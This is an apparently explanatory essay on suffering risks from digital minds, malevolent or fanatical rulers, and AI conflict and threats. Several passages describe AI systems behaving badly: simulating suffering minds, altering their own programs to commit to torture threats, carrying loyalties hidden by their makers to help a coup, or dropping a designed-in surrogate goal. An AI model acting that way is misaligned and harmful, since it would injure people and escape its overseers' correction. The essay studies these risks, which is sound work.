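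However, the designer of a digital worker might be able to leave pain out, whereas a farmer has to work with animals that already feel it. The saving can also disappear. DiGiovanni mentions that meat, milk and eggs produced without animals may one day eliminate the demand for farmed ones. If the animal-free versions became cheaper and people liked them as much, even shoppers who don't care about animal suffering would switch.

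DiGiovanni also treats slavery, except for its corporal punishment, as an example of this mechanism. Slaveholders generally wanted labour rather than suffering, and they allowed the suffering because they gave too little moral consideration to the people they enslaved. This precedent is especially worrying because enslaved people could describe what was happening to them in words the slaveholders understood, and for centuries that did not free them.

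Digital workers could be worse or better off than enslaved people were. Enslaved people could rebel, escape and publish accounts of their lives, and they had allies who campaigned for abolition. A program might have none of these options. Daniel worries that the first artificial beings able to suffer might be "voiceless", unable to communicate in written language, so that people could hurt them in large numbers without noticing. On the other hand, a programmer might be able to redesign a digital worker to enjoy its work, which no slaveholder could do to a person.

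Researchers experiment on animals to gain information. DiGiovanni expects advanced civilisations to have strong reasons to learn about the universe, and thinks they might treat some beings as people now treat laboratory animals. A moderate amount of concern can reduce the suffering while letting the research continue. Since 1959, researchers have had the "Three Rs" as a guide: replace animals with other methods, reduce the number used and refine procedures to cause less suffering. The cost of housing and feeding animals also limits how many a laboratory keeps, and inspectors can visit, but software would be cheaper to multiply and harder to inspect.

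All three precedents involve beings that certainly can suffer or, in the case of some laboratory species, very probably can. They are good evidence that ordinary motives can produce suffering on a large scale, but not evidence about whether future programs will be able to feel.

### Digital workers in a space economy

Baumann divides incidental s-risks by whether the agent wants economic production, information or entertainment. A civilisation spread over many star systems would need a lot of planning and coordination, and DiGiovanni imagines that those in power could force astronomical numbers of digital beings to do this work.

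An AI's goal need not sound harmful to cause suffering. Writers on AI often imagine a "paperclip maximiser", an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Tomasik notes that such an AI would need intelligent robots to run its factories, mines and power stations, and scientists and engineers to design them. If those robots and researchers could suffer, making paperclips would put a vast number of them at risk.

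Tomasik also worries about "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger program that each do one job and might suffer. An advanced AI might find certain learning algorithms useful for its calculations and run them throughout a Matrioshka brain, nested shells of computers around a star, powered by its light. If the algorithms were similar enough to the processes behind pain in human brains, we might have to say that they suffer, even if the AI as a whole were content or felt nothing.

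In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), Tomasik expects most of the suffering of these agents to come from how designers build them, and little from angry owners kicking their robots. He also thinks people would find it hard to sympathise with calculations on a computer cluster that have no face or voice, so a charity for such programs would have trouble raising money.

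### Whether learning requires pain

Baumann offers a reason to think digital workers might suffer even if their owners treated them well. Animals evolved to feel pain, which suggests that negative signals make learning more efficient, and a sufficiently complex program might suffer when it receives them. Metzinger adds a commercial motive. Companies will want to create unavoidable suffering, he argues, as soon as it helps AI systems learn faster, for example by giving them a motivation that works across many tasks and that they can't switch off. (A company that did this knowingly would come close to causing the suffering on purpose.)

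Reinforcement learning raises this worry most directly. At each step, a program takes an action, ends up in a new situation and receives a number, its "reward". Over many attempts, it learns which actions bring the highest total reward. Tomasik describes an experiment in which a simulated mouse in a maze received 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for running into a wall and −0.1 for every other move, so it did best by taking a short route and avoiding the walls.

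Tomasik argues that reinforcement-learning programs deserve a very small amount of moral concern. One reason is that neuroscientists have found that the brain's dopamine system works much like temporal-difference learning, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the program corrects its predictions after every step. He also thinks that sentience comes in degrees. If it had appeared suddenly, two completely unconscious parents would at some point in evolution have had a fully conscious child, which seems unlikely given how similar parents and children are.

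This argument makes a sharp boundary implausible, but it doesn't show that the simplest learners have any sentience. A property can come in degrees and still be completely absent in some cases, as baldness is in a man with a full head of hair.

Even if Tomasik is right, each simple program would matter very little. He guesses that one learning step in a fruit fly matters thousands of times as much as one in a reinforcement learner, though he admits he made the number up. Since a computer can learn thousands of times as fast as a fly, he concludes that the programs on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect. Matching all the world's insects would take around 10¹⁹ such laptops, one for each insect. More sophisticated programs, the kind that would run a space economy, could matter much more.

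The best-known reply to the worry about negative rewards comes from the mathematics, and Tomasik sets it out himself. Take a program that runs for a fixed number of steps, T, and tries to maximise its total reward:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Now add the same constant, c, to every reward. The new total is

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) + T × c

The extra term is the same whatever the program does, so the best course of action doesn't change. For example, suppose no single reward is lower than −1, and that over 100 steps one strategy earns −5 in total and another earns −20. Adding 2 to every reward makes them all positive and changes the totals to 195 and 180. The first strategy is still 15 ahead, so the program will still learn to choose it.

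It would be very odd if this edit turned a miserable program into a happy one. The sign of a reward is therefore poor evidence of whether a program feels pain or pleasure, and engineers can't protect a program simply by making its rewards positive. Tomasik quotes lecture notes in which Lenhart Schubert makes this point with an injured robot. If the robot still yells for help after the change, its pain has apparently not gone away.

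The sign of the rewards does affect behaviour if a program can end its own run. If stopping counts as zero, a program with only negative rewards will try to stop as soon as possible, while one with only positive rewards will try to continue. Tomasik considers using this difference to distinguish suffering from happiness, but rejects it because people who knew exactly when they would die could still tell pain from pleasure. He finds it more plausible that negative experiences are those a being tries to escape and avoid in future. Even that distinction is unclear for simple programs, such as one that balances a pole, which could be seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one.

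Learners need some way to tell better outcomes from worse ones, but that doesn't mean the worse ones have to hurt. The philosopher David Pearce imagines beings motivated entirely by "gradients of well-being", for whom a mistake would feel less good than a success but wouldn't feel bad. Nobody has shown that a mind as capable as a human's could work this way. The fact that animals evolved to feel pain is limited evidence against it, because evolution wasn't a search for painless alternatives.

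### Simulations that contain minds

An agent that wants information might create minds by accident. Baumann suggests that an advanced AI could run many simulations to learn about human psychology or to predict what other agents will do. Tomasik thinks a superintelligent AI might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet to learn which aliens are likely to exist. Scientists might also simulate creatures that never evolved anywhere. Many wild animals die painfully soon after birth, and an accurate simulation of their evolution would include those deaths.

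Simulated wars could involve suffering too. Some game programs already choose their moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations and favours moves that tend to end well. The soldiers in these games are too simple to raise much concern. But an AI facing a real enemy might simulate many battles in far more detail, with soldiers whose fear and injuries affected the outcome.

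Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mind crime", because the AI causes the harm through its own thinking. *Mindcrime*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes three ways it could happen. An AI might model individual humans so closely that the models are people, or model alien civilisations in enough detail that the simulated aliens are conscious. It might also build conscious subagents to do part of its thinking, much like the workers Tomasik describes.

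In an example from Arbital, an AI tries to understand a man named Fred, who may be unhappy. It considers thousands or even millions of hypotheses about him, each of which is a program it runs to predict what he would do. If the programs are detailed enough, many of them may suffer as an unhappy Fred would. The AI then deletes the ones that don't match his behaviour. The entry describes deleting a conscious program as murder, but that is a separate wrong from causing suffering, since deletion would end the program's pain.

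A more accurate model of Fred may be more likely to suffer because pain affects what people do. Pain narrows their attention, changes what they remember and makes them give up sooner. A program that predicts all these effects must reproduce much of the process that causes them. If suffering consists of that process, the program will suffer too. DiGiovanni thinks the people or AIs running such a simulation might leave the suffering in to keep the results accurate, or to save time and effort.

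But many predictions don't need this much detail. Insurers can estimate next year's deaths among their customers without modelling anyone's mind. Detailed simulations also use more computing power, so an agent that wants to conserve it will often have a reason to leave minds out. Mind crime therefore seems most likely when rough statistics aren't accurate enough, as in a contest with one clever opponent, or when computing power is so plentiful that nobody bothers to conserve it.

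If these simulations did contain minds, the number of victims could be very large:

runs × minds per run × share of minds that suffer severely

According to the estimate Metzinger uses, about 108 billion humans have lived so far. Suppose a civilisation simulates human history a million times, and one simulated person in ten suffers severely. The number of severely suffering people is

1,000,000 × 108 billion × 0.1 = 1.08 × 10¹⁶

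This is more than a million times the present human population. If the civilisation takes shortcuts and simulates only one person in 10,000 in full detail, the number falls to about a trillion. Every input except the 108 billion is invented, so the calculation is useful mainly for seeing how much the result depends on the shortcuts.

Simulating evolution might cause enough suffering to cross Daniel's threshold for an s-risk. If a perfect simulation of life on Earth contained all the suffering of the original, a thousand runs would contain a thousand times as much suffering as has occurred on Earth so far. It is unknown whether any civilisation could have the resources for even one such run.

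### Sentient characters in violent games

People have long enjoyed watching violence. Baumann mentions gladiator fights, public executions, and modern films and video games. Films and games have no victims because their characters aren't real. If future games had sentient characters, players might cause real suffering while thinking of it as fiction. A player who enjoyed that suffering for its own sake would be a sadist, and the harm would be agential.

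Game designers have already tried reinforcement learning on enemy characters. Tomasik reports that McPartland and Gallagher trained a character for a shooting game with a penalty of 1.0 when it was killed and 0.000002 when it was wounded, so one death counted as much as 500,000 wounds. He expects such penalties to become more questionable as characters become more lifelike, though he doesn't claim that this character suffered appreciably.

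Tomasik suggests some remedies that would barely affect gameplay. Designers could finish training a character before release, so that during play it only applies what it has already learnt. In games such as *Creatures*, where players can punish their AI pets, a pet could faint once the punishment reached a limit. He admits that regulation might drive the cruellest games underground and make them more attractive to some players.

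Entertainment may create fewer minds than industry, because people have only so many hours to spend on it. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts about the future of sentient computer systems, or digital minds. The median expert expected only 10 per cent of digital minds to have a social function, meaning that they would be designed to converse with humans. One reason given was that each person might want only one. But about a third of the experts thought most digital minds would be social. A crowded game could also have thousands of characters for one player.

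### Could a program suffer at all?

All of these scenarios, apart from the historical precedents, assume that a program can suffer. Functionalists, who believe that a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, generally accept this. If a computer carried out the same processes as a suffering brain, they would expect it to suffer. Others think consciousness depends on living tissue or on some other physical feature that ordinary computers lack. Just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, they think even a perfect simulation of a brain in pain would feel nothing.

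This dispute is hard to settle by experiment because, as *The Interests of Digital Minds* points out, there are no clear and universally accepted criteria for when a system has experiences such as pleasure and pain. The paper also notes that some people doubt that any machine could ever be conscious.

Tomasik uses an imagined robot to show how easily a simple test for sentience can go wrong. According to global-workspace theory, the brain processes most information unconsciously and makes the most important items conscious by broadcasting them to its other parts. The robot has sensors for light, temperature and energy, and it sends whichever reading is furthest from normal to the rest of its program, which stores the reading and uses it to guide the robot's behaviour. The robot roughly fits the theory, but most people would say it isn't sentient, while Tomasik thinks it is very slightly sentient.

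Metzinger argues that suffering has four necessary conditions, so a system that lacks any of them can't suffer. One is conscious experience. Another is a conscious model of oneself, because a being that suffers experiences the suffering as its own. If he is right, engineers could prevent suffering even in a conscious system by leaving out the self-model. But he doesn't claim that the conditions are sufficient, and he acknowledges that science still lacks a theory of consciousness.

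In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed people who had thought about these questions. They asked only about digital minds with at least roughly a human capacity for welfare. The median participant thought there was a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73 per cent chance that somebody will eventually create one.

| Digital minds exist by | Median probability |
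|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Participants thought simulated brains were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected machine-learning systems to achieve this first because developers are investing much more in them. If that happened by 2040, the median forecast was that within five years digital minds would have as much total capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

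These numbers probably overstate how confident experts in general are. Caviola and Saad recruited many participants through digital-minds research groups and AI safety organisations, and they warn that people who consider digital minds plausible or important were probably overrepresented. They also mention a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in which AI researchers and the American public both gave a median estimate of 2050 for the year by which AI systems with subjective experience are as likely as not to exist. Although the two groups agreed, neither could check its answer.

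The survey is more useful for the reasons and disagreements it records. Participants disagreed widely about what share of digital minds people would create on purpose. Many expected almost none, many expected almost all, and the median was 37 per cent. Those who expected a low share thought digital minds might emerge as a side effect of building more capable systems, without anyone realising. Participants also expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds could feel. If they are right, agents choosing between workers that feel pain and workers that don't will often underestimate the suffering and spend too little to avoid it.

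### Metzinger's case for a moratorium

Because of this uncertainty, Metzinger proposes a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He fears that such research could cause an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a rapid spread of experiences that the systems having them would avoid if they could. He thinks one such explosion already happened when animals with complex nervous systems evolved.

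He starts from the principle that nobody should risk adding to the suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Artificial suffering could be vast and impossible to reverse, and nobody can calculate the risk without a theory of consciousness, or of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals. He considers it unethical to take such a risk, and he wants researchers to study the problem during the ban. Depending on what they learn, the ban could end before 2050 or continue after it.

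*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects the proposed moratorium as unsound in its current form because it rests on a category error, meaning that it treats something as a kind of thing it isn't. If machines are the wrong kind of thing to suffer, a ban would protect nobody. But someone who is only fairly sure of this still has to decide how much risk to accept. Even a 10 per cent chance that the objection is wrong would matter if trillions of minds were at stake.

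The ban is also difficult to apply in practice because it depends on what researchers know. If digital minds emerge as a side effect of ordinary AI development, a company can say that it never knowingly took the risk, and it has a reason not to investigate. The research needed to prevent artificial suffering might also be the first to produce it, as Metzinger concedes. He credits Magnus Vinding with the warning that malevolent people could use the results to cause suffering more effectively.

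Caviola and Saad asked their participants about a similar ban on creating digital minds until 2040, and opinions leaned slightly in favour. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents worried that a delay would postpone protective measures and lead to the first digital minds appearing later, when more was at stake. Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for digital minds. Anthropic was the only leading AI company they knew of that had publicly acknowledged the possibility of digital minds, and it had started to assess the welfare of its own models.

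### Minds designed to be happy

If programs can suffer, they can presumably be happy too. DiGiovanni cites Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, among others, for the argument that digital minds could be cheaper to create than biological ones, easier to design for happiness and more productive. They might then replace most biological minds in the long run, which would end much of the suffering that comes with biology.

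This could make the saving in the inequality negative. Suppose happy workers make fewer mistakes, so the mine with painless workers costs £950,000 to run instead of £1,050,000. The harmful method now costs £50,000 more than the alternative, and even the indifferent agent will choose happy workers. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants expected this kind of commercial pressure, because happier digital minds might be more stable and easier to sell. Others thought digital minds might be able to change themselves to avoid bad experiences.

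This argument is in tension with Metzinger's claim that companies will want suffering because it speeds up learning, but both could be true at different stages. A company might train one worker painfully and then sell a billion contented copies, so most of the suffering would occur before the copies went to work. The median participant in the survey expected only 10 per cent of digital minds' welfare to occur before deployment, partly because trained systems are cheap to copy. A few participants thought training might be so intense that it would account for most of the strong feelings, good or bad.

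The argument for happy minds is most convincing for workers whose mood affects their output. It is weaker for a subroutine that performs the same calculation however it feels, or for a simulated Fred, whose misery is part of what the AI is trying to predict. In these cases, the agent would prevent the suffering only if it cared about it, either on its own or because somebody made it care.

Survey participants were mildly optimistic about the total welfare of digital minds in the first decade. Their median forecast was 5 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), although 20 per cent expected total welfare to be negative. A positive total would not rule out an s-risk, because happy minds do not cancel out suffering ones under any of the definitions.

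## Agential suffering: harm that powerful agents intend

An agential s-risk requires an agent that wants suffering and has enough power to cause it on an astronomical scale. The agent could be a person, a group or an AI. It might want suffering for its own sake, as a sadist does, or as leverage. In the *Black Mirror* story, Matt has nothing against Greta and torments her only to make her obey.

So far, extreme power has seldom stayed in extremely cruel hands for more than a few decades. Cruel rulers die or lose wars, and their successors are often milder. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe how lock-in could remove these limits. They imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient, highly capable AI and the technology to copy their own minds into computers, so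 that they would never have to die. Such a ruler's wish to cause suffering would last as long as he did, and so would his power, since nobody would be left to take it away.

Even without such technology, the most extreme regimes are hard to overthrow from within. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues point out that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, that foreign invasions ended the Nazi and Khmer Rouge regimes, and that North Korea's has survived since 1948. They expect advanced AI to help such regimes with surveillance and propaganda, and to concentrate economic and military power in fewer hands.

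A cruel regime could cause suffering on a vast scale while controlling only a small part of the universe. Althaus and colleagues also consider a future divided among many powers, in which fanatics permanently hold 1 per cent of the reachable universe. That would be more than a million galaxies, based on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for their slowest probes. Other powers might leave the regime alone because the losses from an attack would be too great, because they respected its independence, or because they doubted that its digital victims could feel anything.

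### Malevolent leaders

Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" for people who score very high on at least some of the four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad.

| Trait | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | Manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with little regard for morality |
| Narcissism | An inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration |
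| Psychopathy | Callousness, boldness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt |
| Sadism | Pleasure in other people's pain |

People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. DiGiovanni considers this correlation worrying because sadism alone would not make anyone powerful. If it often comes with skill at manipulation and a strong desire for status, people who want to cause suffering may be unusually good at gaining the power to do so.

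Psychologists have observed a mild form of sadism in the laboratory. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, offered 71 people a choice between killing bugs, helping someone else kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring the pain of ice water. Nineteen chose to kill the bugs by dropping them into a modified coffee grinder, though a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. People who scored higher for sadism were more likely to choose this job. In a second experiment, participants could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. Several dark traits predicted who would do this when it took no effort, but only the sadists were willing to do a boring task first for the chance.

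Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2018), in *The Dark Core of Personality*, gave more than 2,500 people questionnaires on nine dark traits and found that one general factor accounted for much of the overlap between the traits. They called it the Dark Factor and described it as a tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense, along with beliefs that justify doing so. It resembles the general factor of intelligence, which explains why people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others.

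The traits share a factor but are not interchangeable. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers observe that some people are aggressive because they cannot control their impulses, some because aggression gets them what they want, and some because they enjoy it. Only the last group wants suffering for its own sake, but a ruler in the second group could still cause a great deal of it while crushing opponents.

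### What these studies can tell us about dictators

Neither experiment involved anyone with political power, and choosing to kill bugs is very different from running a prison camp. The evidence about dictators comes from history. Althaus and Baumann recount that after the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had the plotters' executions filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film repeatedly. They also describe Stalin giving detailed instructions for torturing his victims.

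Such stories can be biased because biographers look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who caused great harm, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge, and may overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Power may make people crueller, and chaos in a country may favour anyone willing to betray and kill, whatever their personality was before.

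Althaus and Baumann think that fanatical ideologies have probably shaped history more than the personalities of individual leaders. They focus on personality partly because tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for political stability, while few pay attention to malevolent traits. They argue that personality still matters within an ideology, as the contrast between Stalin and his successors suggests. Since psychopathy strongly predicts murder, they also think it would be odd if such traits played no part in large-scale murder.

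The studies support the claim that dark traits exist, tend to occur together, and could plausibly influence what rulers do. They cannot show how much less harm a kinder person would have done in Stalin's position.

### How common such people are

In *What is malevolence?*, Althaus and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 16 samples (11,497 adults) that found psychopathy in about 4.5 per cent of the general population and 12.9 per cent of certain professional groups, including managers and executives. With a stricter checklist that emphasises criminal behaviour, the figure for the general population was 1.2 per cent.

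Estimates of narcissistic personality disorder vary just as much. In a sample of 43,093 American adults, 6.2 per cent qualified if at least one of their symptoms caused problems at work or in their social lives. When researchers required every symptom that counted to cause distress or problems, only 1 per cent of the same adults qualified.

People with dangerous traits could be a small share of the population but a much larger share of its leaders. If they were 2 per cent of the population and five times as likely as others to become leaders, they would make up about 9 per cent of leaders. The factor of five is invented, but the higher figure for managers is consistent with an effect of this kind.

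These estimates may miss the most dangerous people. Standard measures of psychopathy give higher scores to impulsive people, who often end up in prison rather than in government. *Reimagining malevolence* similarly argues that the usual tests pick out people whose harmfulness is most visible, while psychopaths with good self-control may do more damage in the long run. Many tests also rely on honest answers, and a clever person who wants power has good reason to lie.

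Knowing someone personally is not a much more reliable way to detect malevolence. Althaus and Baumann note that Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and that Harry Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements. Malevolent people can also hold sincere moral beliefs. Stalin repeatedly risked prison for communism before he came to power, and Hitler tried to put his dinner guests off meat by describing the suffering of animals in slaughterhouses.

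### How AI could help a small group take power

Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep offices running, and enough of them can stop the attempt by refusing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people a ruler now depends on. They worry about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with loyalties that their makers have hidden, and a few people keeping the most useful capabilities for themselves.

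Such a coup could put someone other than a sadist in charge, such as an ambitious person with ordinary values or someone who believed they had to act before a rival did. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues accept that fanatics and malevolent people may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup. They worry more about how differently such people would behave afterwards, because an ordinary usurper would probably keep some humility and some concern for other people's welfare.

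Making AI obey its users would not prevent this kind of s-risk, and could make the harm easier to inflict. An AI that carried out Stalin's wishes would be more dangerous than one that ignored them. This is one reason DiGiovanni doubts that progress in AI alignment would reliably reduce s-risks, even though alignment could prevent an uncontrolled AI from causing suffering for its own reasons.

### Hatred and punishment

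Baumann lists hatred and retribution alongside sadism as motives for agential s-risks, since people can want others to suffer without enjoying it. People often hate those they see as "them" rather than "us", and many atrocities have targeted people for their religion, ethnic group or political beliefs. Retribution means making people suffer because they deserve it, beyond what is needed to deter crime or reform the criminal.

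These motives are probably much more common than pure sadism because people can feel them without thinking of themselves as cruel. Someone who would be horrified to see a stranger tortured may be pleased when a murderer suffers, and may take that pleasure as a sign of a good conscience. Being ready to punish is also useful because it discourages people from attacking or cheating. DiGiovanni notes that support for retribution appears throughout history, which suggests that it isn't limited to a few cultures and could last far into the future.

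Surveys give some idea of how common such feelings are. *What is malevolence?* draws on answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Nearly 17 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. More than a fifth said they would take a punch if it meant someone they disliked got two.

Althaus and colleagues interpret the first answer as a sign of sadistic preferences. But the question doesn't specify who the victims are. Someone who pictured a war criminal could agree out of a desire for justice, while a sadist might agree with no particular offence in mind. The answers show that many people sometimes want others to suffer, but not whether they enjoy that suffering or think it is deserved.

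Another survey, for *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, asked more directly about punishment. Althaus and colleagues questioned 1,084 people and counted those who agreed that we should create a hell for evil people if none existed, chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and also said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it.

| Countries | Share who gave all three answers |
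|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, Pakistan | 11–14% |
| China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | 19–25% |

Belief in hell cannot fully explain these results, because most people in China are not religious. The numbers for single countries are rough, however. If the participants were spread evenly over the six countries, each country had about 180, and a result of 12 per cent could easily be five points too high or too low. Agreeing with a sentence about hell also has no consequences, and many of those who agreed might refuse to send anyone there if they had to watch.

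### Why punishment could grow without limit

People who punish have always faced a limit, which is that their victims die. Mind uploading could remove it. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people. If each of them suffered for a billion years, the total would be

80,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 8 × 10¹⁶ years of suffering

If the 108 billion people who have lived so far averaged 30 years each, they lived about 3.2 × 10¹² years in total, so the punishment would last roughly 25,000 times as long as all human lives to date combined. Daniel's threshold for an s-risk also includes animal suffering, which might be far greater. But a regime that could store its victims as software could also copy them.

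A rule that limits punishment to the seriousness of the crime would keep total punishment finite and fairly small. Fanatical ideologies often lack such a rule and define the guilty very broadly. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus warns that fanatics may count everyone who rejects their beliefs as a wrongdoer, which would include most of humanity. He suggests this could be even more worrying than sadism. A sadist might be satisfied with a limited number of victims, but someone who believes punishing the wicked is a duty has a reason to continue until all of them have been punished.

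Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanaticism by its complete certainty, its division of humanity into good and evil, and its willingness to use any means. They judge that it was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800. In a reply to a critic of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, they argue that people who simply want to conquer seek territory or obedience, have no reason to torment anyone forever, and are more open to compromise than fanatics.

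The historical claim is disputed. In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a sociologist from Indonesia points out that anti-communist massacres killed between 500,000 and a million people there in 1965–66, and that Western powers that considered themselves liberal and rational encouraged them. The reply is that fanatical anti-communism drove the killings and that liberal states betrayed their own principles by supporting them.

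Another commenter objects that communists can excuse their crimes in the same way. The objection has merit, because if committing an atrocity is enough to make a government count as fanatical, fanaticism and atrocity are linked by definition. The better reply in the discussion is that liberal democracies have a free press, elections and independent courts that can expose and correct crimes. Historians can check this claim without first deciding who was a fanatic.

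### When a threat pays

Threats can lead to suffering even when nobody wants it. Suppose an agent demands something from a target and threatens to torture a large number of digital minds if the target refuses. The threatener gains 10 if the target gives in and loses 2 if it has to carry out the threat, because torture uses resources. If it makes no threat, it gets 0. Write p for the chance that the target gives in. The average result of threatening is then

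10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2

This is positive when p is greater than one in six. If the threatener always keeps its word, suffering follows whenever the target refuses.

| Chance that the target gives in | Average result of threatening | Does the threat pay? | Chance that suffering follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | No | None, because there is no threat |
| 20% | 0.4 | Yes | 80% |
| 50% | 4 | Yes | 50% |
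| 90% | 8.8 | Yes | 10% |

Threats are most likely to end in torture when the target usually refuses but gives in just often enough to make threatening worthwhile. An agent that threatens only when it expects to gain won't threaten a target known never to give in. If the target always gives in, it loses a lot but no torture follows.

The threshold depends on how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. If it lost 0.1 instead of 2 by torturing the minds, it would gain on average from making the threat whenever the target had more than about a 1 per cent chance of giving in. Cheap computing could therefore encourage threats that would not be worth making if they required armies and prisons.

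The example also assumes that the threatener would carry out the threat. Once the target has refused, torture would leave the threatener 2 worse off and gain it nothing, so a threatener that thought only about the present would back down. A target that knew this could safely refuse. To be believed, the threatener has to care about its reputation, bind itself in advance, or be the kind of agent that would carry out the threat anyway. Althaus and colleagues think fanatics have an advantage here, since people readily believe that a fanatic would start a world war. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people to be more willing to make threats, and cite a study that linked Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy to the use of threats of punishment at work.

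An AI could commit itself to a threat more firmly than a person could, for example by altering its own program so that it had to carry the threat out. If the target had also programmed itself never to give in, and neither knew about the other's decision in time, the torture would go ahead even though both would have preferred to avoid it. An agent that cares a great deal about suffering gives others more reason to make such threats, because threatening to torture strangers is pointless if the target does not care about them.

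### Why costly conflicts happen

War raises a similar puzzle, since both sides could avoid the losses from fighting by agreeing beforehand on a division that each prefers to war. Suppose two sides compete for resources worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning them all, but would lose 10 in the fighting either way. Each can therefore expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so both would do better with any division that gives each between 40 and 60.

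The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) how rational sides can still end up fighting. One cause is private information. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100, and a war would leave each 10 worse off. If each believes it has a 65 per cent chance of winning, each expects 65 − 10 = 55 from a war, and no peaceful split of the 100 can give both that much. They could compare their strengths, but each has a reason to exaggerate, so neither can trust what the other tells it.

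The sides may also be unable to trust each other's promises. If one side will be much stronger next year, it can offer an equal share today but cannot guarantee that it won't demand more later, so its rival may decide to fight while the odds are still even. Finally, some things are hard to divide, such as a holy site that both sides consider theirs alone.

DiGiovanni expects the same causes to apply to advanced AIs if they behave like rational players in a game. AIs might be able to solve some of these problems better than governments can, for instance by revealing parts of their programs to show what they know or how they will act. But they could also face a new problem if separate laboratories trained them with different ideas of fairness. One AI might insist on an equal split, while the other insisted on 55 per cent because it had contributed more. If each had a fixed policy of rejecting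 offers it considered unfair, they would fight even though each would have preferred the other's offer to war.

Fanatics make several of these problems worse. They tend to overestimate their chances of winning. The armed group ISIS went to war in Iraq and Syria in 2014 with perhaps $2 billion a year, against a coalition whose leading member spent hundreds of billions on its armed forces. Fanatics may also treat any compromise as a betrayal of something sacred. Some even welcome war, so they have no reason to settle just to avoid it.

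Baumann thinks a large enough war could itself be an s-risk, both because of the combatants' suffering and because war strengthens sadism, hatred and the desire for revenge. In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel treats conflict as a separate route to s-risks because it can produce suffering that everyone involved would rather avoid.

### Surrogate goals

Baumann has proposed making threats against an AI less harmful by giving the AI a "surrogate goal". Its designers would make it care about something harmless that it previously had no reason to care about, such as preventing anyone from making a certain kind of metal ball. The AI would still care just as much about preventing suffering, but it would be equally willing to make concessions to prevent the balls from being made.

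In the earlier example, a threatener could then threaten to make the balls instead of threatening torture. If the AI were just as likely to give in, and making the balls took no more resources than torture, the threatener would lose nothing by switching. If the AI refused, the threatener would make the balls and nobody would suffer. DiGiovanni describes this as a form of "safe Pareto improvement", a way of delegating decisions that leaves every side at least as well off as before.

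However, if making the balls cost only 1, threats would be worth making whenever the chance of the AI giving in was above one in eleven, rather than one in six. The AI might then receive more threats and have to make more concessions, even though the threats were less terrible. Its designers would need to choose a surrogate that costs about as much to produce as the harm it replaces, or give the AI a policy that keeps extra threats from being worth making.

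The threatener must also know about the surrogate goal and believe it is real. If it suspects a trick, it will go back to threatening torture. The AI has to protect the goal as well, since it might later decide that metal balls don't matter and remove the goal. Surrogate goals don't help against sadists or people who want revenge, because they want the suffering itself.

### Would space colonies fight for ever?

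Émile Torres (2018) argues in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* that settling space would probably lead to wars that nobody could resolve. Evolution and technology would gradually turn colonists into different species with different cultures and values. They would have little reason to trust one another and might own weapons far more destructive than today's.

Within a country, police and courts give people less reason to attack a neighbour out of fear. Torres argues that no government could play this role across space because the distances are too great. If a colony 50 light years away asked for help, it would wait at least a century for a reply. Torres also doubts that the threat of retaliation would keep the peace between colonies, and concludes that people should delay settling space, perhaps indefinitely.

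The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in 2019 in *Space Colonization Remains the Only Long-Term Option for Humanity*. He accepts that suffering risks belong in any discussion of settling space, but finds Torres's picture of endless war unconvincing. He is more worried that such arguments will delay or prevent a flourishing future.

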